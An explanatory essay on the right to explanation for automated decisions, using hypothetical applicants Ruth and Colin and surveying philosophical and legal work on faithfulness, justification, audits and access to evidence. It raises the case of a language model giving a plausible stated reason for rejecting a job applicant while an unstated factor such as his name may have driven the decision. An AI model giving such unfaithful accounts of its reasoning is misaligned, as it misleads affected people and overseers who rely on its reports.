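A human reviewer might not notice anything wrong. The recruiter who checks Colin's rejection sees one CV and one sensible reason, but not what the model would have written about the same CV under a woman's name. If she had been checking a scorecard instead, a strange row might have made her question the decision.

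The employer can test the stated reason by changing the CV and rerunning the model. Suppose it runs Colin's CV 100 times and gets 20 recommendations to interview him. It then adds two years of managing staff to the CV, and the number rises to 70. That is good evidence that the stated reason affected the decision. If the employer instead changes only his name to a woman's and gets 24, it has learned almost nothing, because a difference of four could easily be chance. To detect a true gap of four points reliably, it would need about 1,700 runs of each version, or tests across many applicants' CVs. Checking a reason given in the letter is therefore much easier than finding an influence the letter leaves out, which the employer must also think of before it can test for it.

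In the experiment, the model recommended interviewing Colin in 20 of 100 runs on an unchanged CV, so his rejection was partly due to luck. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit language models' explanations, partly because both the answers and the explanations can vary between runs. An employer could reduce the role of luck by running the model many times and taking the majority answer, but it would then have to choose which of dozens of explanations to send Colin, and they might give different reasons.

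A lender can avoid much of this by having a scorecard make the decision instead of the language model. The model could extract figures from payslips and bank statements, and someone could check them before they go into the scorecard. The lender could then take its reasons from the scorecard's rows and show the applicant the figures behind them. It would also have to explain any strange rows, as Ruth's bank does.

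## Are people owed an explanation, or something else?

Colin's employer could spend a lot of money checking whether its language model's reason for rejecting him was true. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether he has a moral claim to that reason, whatever the law gives him. Critics of a right to explanation mostly agree that employers and banks should treat people fairly, but they doubt that explaining individual decisions is a good way to achieve that.

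### Planning ahead and speaking up

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a computer model to rate its teachers, partly to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and its formula private, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. *The Right to Explanation*, by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), uses this case to argue that people have a moral right to reasons from any powerful institution they cannot realistically avoid, even when people rather than computers make the decisions.

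On her account, something is a right only if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, nothing else would protect that interest equally well, and nobody could reasonably reject the burden it imposes. She calls the interest here informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan around them, and challenge mistakes and unfairness. They cannot do much of this if they have to guess what the rules are.

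Vredenburgh's right to explanation would give Ruth two things her letter lacks. The first is the bank's rule and the main reasons for it, so the bank would have to say why time at an address counts. The second is an account of what generally causes people to repay, as opposed to what raises their scores. If people with low card balances repay because they have money to spare when something goes wrong, Ruth would learn that she should build up savings rather than open another card to improve her ratio.

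Vredenburgh thinks bare facts are not enough, and uses the case of Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected after personality tests, to show why. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that this might be evidence of illegal discrimination and complained to the federal agency that enforces employment law. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants with the same information but a different father would have done nothing. Similarly, someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer used the score to judge her trustworthiness, or that it is doubtful evidence of that.

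This is a good answer to the problem of reasons that are true but make no sense, and it would require more than the main laws on explanation clearly do. Vredenburgh is less convincing when she argues that explanations of algorithms take little effort to provide because software can already produce them. That software describes the model but doesn't explain why borrowers behave as they do. Ruth's bank does not know why newcomers repay more often than people who have stayed for two years. To find out, it would have to study its customers, and the study might not find the reason.

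She accepts some inaccuracy in simplified rules, though how much is tolerable depends on what is at stake. If an institution imposes serious harms or controls something people are entitled to, she would forbid decision methods that leave people no chance to understand how to comply. She would allow more abstract explanations for benefits that people compete for, such as jobs. She would also give people free expert help, since few have the time or knowledge to challenge every institution that affects them.

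People who know the general rule behind a decision can sometimes spot a mistake without an explanation of their own case. The Australian government used software to look for people who had claimed too much in benefits, and the software spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. The software would count her as earning $1,000 every fortnight and could bill her for money she was entitled to. Vredenburgh reports that after campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing in detail how the government had produced their own notices.

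The philosophers Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, doubt that self-advocacy can support a general right to explanation. An explanation helps people stand up for themselves only if it is true and they can check it. But for some kinds of decision, nobody can list the criteria in advance, and demanding such explanations makes those decisions worse. An editor choosing between novels, for example, might do a poorer job if she had to use only criteria that a rejected author could verify. Cordasco and Véliz think organisations sometimes owe full explanations anyway, but for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

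Their argument is weaker in Ruth's case than in the novelist's. Lenders know what they are trying to predict, and on the credit data researchers have tested, readable models have often been about as accurate as inscrutable ones.

### Respect, fair procedure and discipline

Another argument is that people deserve reasons even if they can do nothing with them. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), quotes Jerry Mashaw's view that "authority without reason is literally dehumanizing", because it treats a person as an object of power. Mashaw was writing about government agencies, and Strandburg acknowledges that the argument is weaker for private companies, whose customers normally have no say in the companies' goals. But she says the public still has an interest in whether private decisions that shape people's lives are fair.

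If explanations are meant to show respect, the reasons given must be sincere. A bank that sends Ruth a plausible reason it has never checked treats her with no more respect than one that admits it doesn't know the reason. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe people proper consideration when making decisions, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates this duty. On that view, an explanation may be useful evidence that the bank considered Ruth properly, but it would not make up for a failure to do so.

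Arguments from fair procedure start from the idea that people should be able to answer the case against them. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, apply this idea to courts where judges use AI as an aid. A defendant who cannot find out what the software contributed cannot dispute it. The argument also applies well to a welfare office that stops somebody's benefits, but less well to a bank that turns down an applicant, because the bank can do so without having accused her of anything.

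Strandburg's main argument is that people who have to explain their reasoning notice the gaps in it, as schoolchildren do when they have to show their work. They are also more careful if they expect outsiders to read the result. Neither effect depends on Ruth actually reading her letter. American government agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule with their reasons, consider the public's comments and defend the final version, if necessary in court. A court can overturn a rule if the agency ignored something important, even when the judges know less about the subject than the agency.

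This works only if the people who choose the rule write the reasons, preferably before they settle on it. A letter that software generates after the decision does not discipline anyone. Ruth's bank could send 10,000 letters citing "length of residence" without any employee having to say why six months at an address should earn more points than two years. The argument therefore supports making the bank explain its scorecard to a regulator or the public more than it supports making the bank explain each refusal.

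### Doubts about a general right

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, call a right to explanation a good place to start but doubt that it is the best remedy. It leaves individuals to find and fight bad decisions, although very few people have used their existing right to see the data that organisations hold on them. An explanation may not help those who do ask, because even the full inputs and weights of a model may not show that it is unfair. Explanations also tend to come too late. Courts in the United States had been using one piece of software for years before investigators showed that it had treated Black defendants unfairly.

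Some of this burden comes from how lawmakers wrote the right. An American lender must at least tell rejected applicants that they can have its reasons, and many lenders simply send the reasons. In Europe, people usually have to know that the right exists before they can use it. One person's complaint can also benefit others. CK wanted to know why she could not have a €10 phone contract, and her case established what companies throughout the EU must explain. But she was unusually persistent, and it would be unwise to rely on many people doing the same.

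Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue more broadly against such a right. They consider several versions, including a right to have one decision explained and a right to an account of the whole system, and argue that each is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people really want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

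A defender can reply that rarity matters less when nobody can tell in advance who will need the protection. Most criminal convictions are sound, but courts don't limit appeals to defendants whose convictions are unsound. Suppose a bank refuses 200,000 people a year, and one explanation in 500 reveals a mistake that nothing else would have caught. Explanations would then reveal mistakes in 400 cases a year, and an extra letter costs the bank very little. This reply supports cheap explanations better than expensive ones. It also fails where something else would catch the same mistakes. For example, showing people their credit files would probably catch the errors in them.

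Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, object to the explanations themselves. They call methods such as LIME "insincere-by-design" because these methods describe a simpler imitation of the model, and so give a rationalisation after the fact instead of the actual reasons. A different imitation could have produced a different explanation, so people cannot safely plan around the one they get. Babic and Cohen think lawmakers should face the choice between a readable model, which may be less accurate, and an unreadable one, rather than pretend that explanation software removes it.

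The experiments on LIME and SHAP mostly support their objection, but it doesn't apply to every post hoc explanation. If a lender reruns its actual model on Daniel's file with twelve months in his job and the model approves him, "you would have passed with twelve months" is true of that model, not just of an imitation. There may be many other true answers, and the lender may have picked this one for its own convenience. That is a reason to give Daniel several tested answers rather than none.

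### Do people know their own reasons?

Before banks used models, Ruth would have dealt with a loan officer, whose reasons might not have been reliable either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often cannot say what influenced them. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

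Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in this situation infer a plausible cause for their choice, much as an onlooker would. A language model may have come up with its reason for rejecting Colin in a similar way. But the shoppers had no real difference to report, and Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people are often right when the true cause is also the obvious one. A loan officer who turns down everyone earning less than $30,000 can presumably say so. Her explanation deserves less trust if she turned Ruth down because of a bad feeling about the interview.

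In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues argued that critics were applying a double standard, because they expected algorithms to be more transparent than human decision-makers have ever been. In his solo paper *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli puts people in the same category as the most complex neural networks, as systems whose inner workings nobody can follow. Society deals with this by accepting explanations of human decisions in terms of beliefs and wishes. For example, people accept that a judge gave a light sentence because she believed the offender was sorry and she wanted to rehabilitate him, without asking what her neurons were doing.

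Zerilli thinks an explanation of this kind is often enough for judging whether an automated decision was justified, as long as it also tracks what the system does. This is a possible answer to Babic and Cohen, since it accepts explanations that leave out the model's internal workings. "The model takes high card balances as a sign of trouble" would be enough for Ruth if applicants with lower balances reliably scored better. But SHAP values are often no better than guessing for predicting whether a score will rise or fall when a person's facts change, so many existing explanations would fail Zerilli's test.

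Strandburg argues that the comparison with people gets the history backwards. The law makes officials give reasons because their minds cannot be inspected and are prone to bias and error. It has never relied on officials to describe their thoughts accurately. Their reasons give other people something to check, and having to give them makes it harder for an official to act on a motive she could not admit to. If models are also opaque and prone to bias and error, that is a reason to demand explanations from the organisations that use them.

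Models and human decision-makers also differ in relevant ways. Stewart (2026) points out in *Beyond Explanation* that a model makes the same decision across thousands of cases, whereas one prejudiced loan officer affects only the people who come to her desk. A lawyer can cross-examine the officer but not the model. But a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80 can be tested precisely, which is rarely true of human judgement. It is fair to ask more of a lender that uses a model if the lender can supply more.

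The charge of a double standard succeeds against one policy, a ban on opaque models that sends lenders back to unrecorded hunches. Applicants may then get worse explanations than before. Vredenburgh avoids the charge because the right she defends also applies to bureaucracies. Karlan and Kugelberg make a different version of the charge, arguing that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on social or natural science.

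### A justification of the rule

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) propose replacing the right to explanation with a right to justification. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moved somebody to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. An American appeal court normally reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without asking what actually motivated the judge. They argue that a hospital using an opaque model to rank patients for kidneys could similarly defend the ranking by pointing to medical need, the chance of success and fair treatment of different groups.

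They also imagine a simple and completely transparent ranking that moves patients down the list if they drive a red sports car. Patients who understood that system would be right to trust it less. Ruth's address row is a milder case of the same problem. A justification would give her what she is missing, because her bank would have to defend the row by pointing to the bad loans it prevents, and she could reply that it prevents too few to justify its effect on one ethnic group.

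But a justification cannot replace a true account of the decision, because a motive can make a decision wrong. The job involves managing staff, which Colin has never done. That is a good normative reason for rejecting him, and it would still be one if the model had actually rejected him because of his name. Babic and colleagues admit in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal court. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination is making the same kind of complaint.

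*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* proposes "justifiable AI" for credit scoring in particular. It borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how somebody reached a conclusion and what supports it. It argues that European courts should read the right to explanation as covering both. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people on relevant information about their "income and expenses and other financial and economic circumstances". If Ruth's Viennese bank had to justify its scorecard in legal terms, it would have to argue that two years at an address is a relevant economic circumstance. She could then object that it isn't, even if time at an address does predict repayment. But the directive's wording requires only an explanation of the assessment, so she would first have to persuade a court to read it more broadly.

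### Evidence she can test

Stewart argues that people who are given an explanation of a decision still need access to evidence about it to challenge it. An applicant may be told that her credit history was too short, but without that evidence she cannot check the explanation, test whether different details would change the decision, or compare herself with other applicants. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 19 countries and recorded how much evidence about the system was available to the people challenging each decision.

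| Access to evidence | Won or settled | Lost | Still going on | Success rate in finished cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

The six people who had full access but still lost were all suing online platforms. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and evidence does not help when the law does not recognise the complaint.

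Stewart warns that the gap between 9 percent and the other rates almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, not just the effect of having evidence. The way Stewart sorted borderline cases probably widens the gap too. In those cases, people who could make a specific, testable claim about the system counted as having partial access, while people with only a general complaint counted as having none. Specific claims are more likely to succeed regardless of how people arrived at them. Only 11 of the cases without access had finished, and one researcher did all the coding.

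The proposal doesn't depend on these figures. Stewart would let people rerun the organisation's system with some of their facts changed and see whether the result changes, without seeing the model's internal workings. In high-risk areas, a licensed representative would do this for them. Ruth could enter two months instead of two years at her address and watch the refusal turn into an approval. Unlike with a letter, she could choose the question and wouldn't have to trust the bank's answer, provided the bank gave her the same model it had used to refuse her.

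She would still need to think of trying a shorter time at her address, and few people would do that unless somebody had told them that the address counted. Even if she found the dip, she might have no legal ground for objecting to it. In the United States, the CFPB's 2026 rule removed the most promising ground, unless she could show that the bank had deliberately used the row as a proxy.

### A person who can look again

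A loan officer who reviews Ruth's application can consider facts the scorecard leaves out, such as her ten years of paying rent on time, and lend to her anyway, whereas an explanation of the scorecard would not get her the loan.

The officer may need an explanation herself, though. Strandburg contrasts a fixed blood alcohol limit, which a court can apply without knowing the science behind it, with a recommended sentence. A judge who may depart from the recommendation can't sensibly decide whether to do so without knowing what it already takes into account. An officer who doesn't know whether the model already accounts for Ruth's rent may count it twice or ignore it.

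People also need someone to ask. When Indiana tested automated welfare decisions, applicants received notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate". State senator Vi Simpson said people used to be able to call their caseworker and learn which document or signature was missing, but now had nobody to call. Vredenburgh wants to provide free experts partly for this reason. These experts could explain a notice, argue on the person's behalf and spot complaints that many people share.

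A human reviewer may defer to the score, or replace the model's bias with her own and then misreport her reasons. Review also helps only the people who ask for it. If the reviewer approves Ruth, other applicants will still lose the same points on the address row.

### An outside audit

An outside auditor can look at everyone's results without waiting for a complaint. This answers Edwards and Veale's objections about the burden on individuals and, if the audit happens before the system is used, about delay too. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Strandburg cites Talia Gillis and Josh Simons, who go further and argue that organisations should justify their models to regulators and other oversight bodies with real power, not to individuals.

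An auditor's conclusion depends on the test. Under a rule of thumb that American employment regulators set out in 1979, a hiring process is suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80 percent of the most successful group's. Ruth's bank approves 70 of every 100 applicants from one ethnic group and 85 of every 100 from another. The ratio is 82 percent, so the scorecard would pass if an auditor applied that rule to lending, even though the bank refuses the first group twice as often. Without the address row, the approval rates would be 79 and 84 percent, a ratio of 94 percent. To find this, an auditor would have to test versions of the scorecard rather than only check the final approval rates.

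Ruth could benefit from a good audit without hearing about it, because the bank might drop the address row before she applied. But an audit of the whole scorecard would not show her why the bank refused her, and it would be very unlikely to reveal that her file contained the wrong credit limit.
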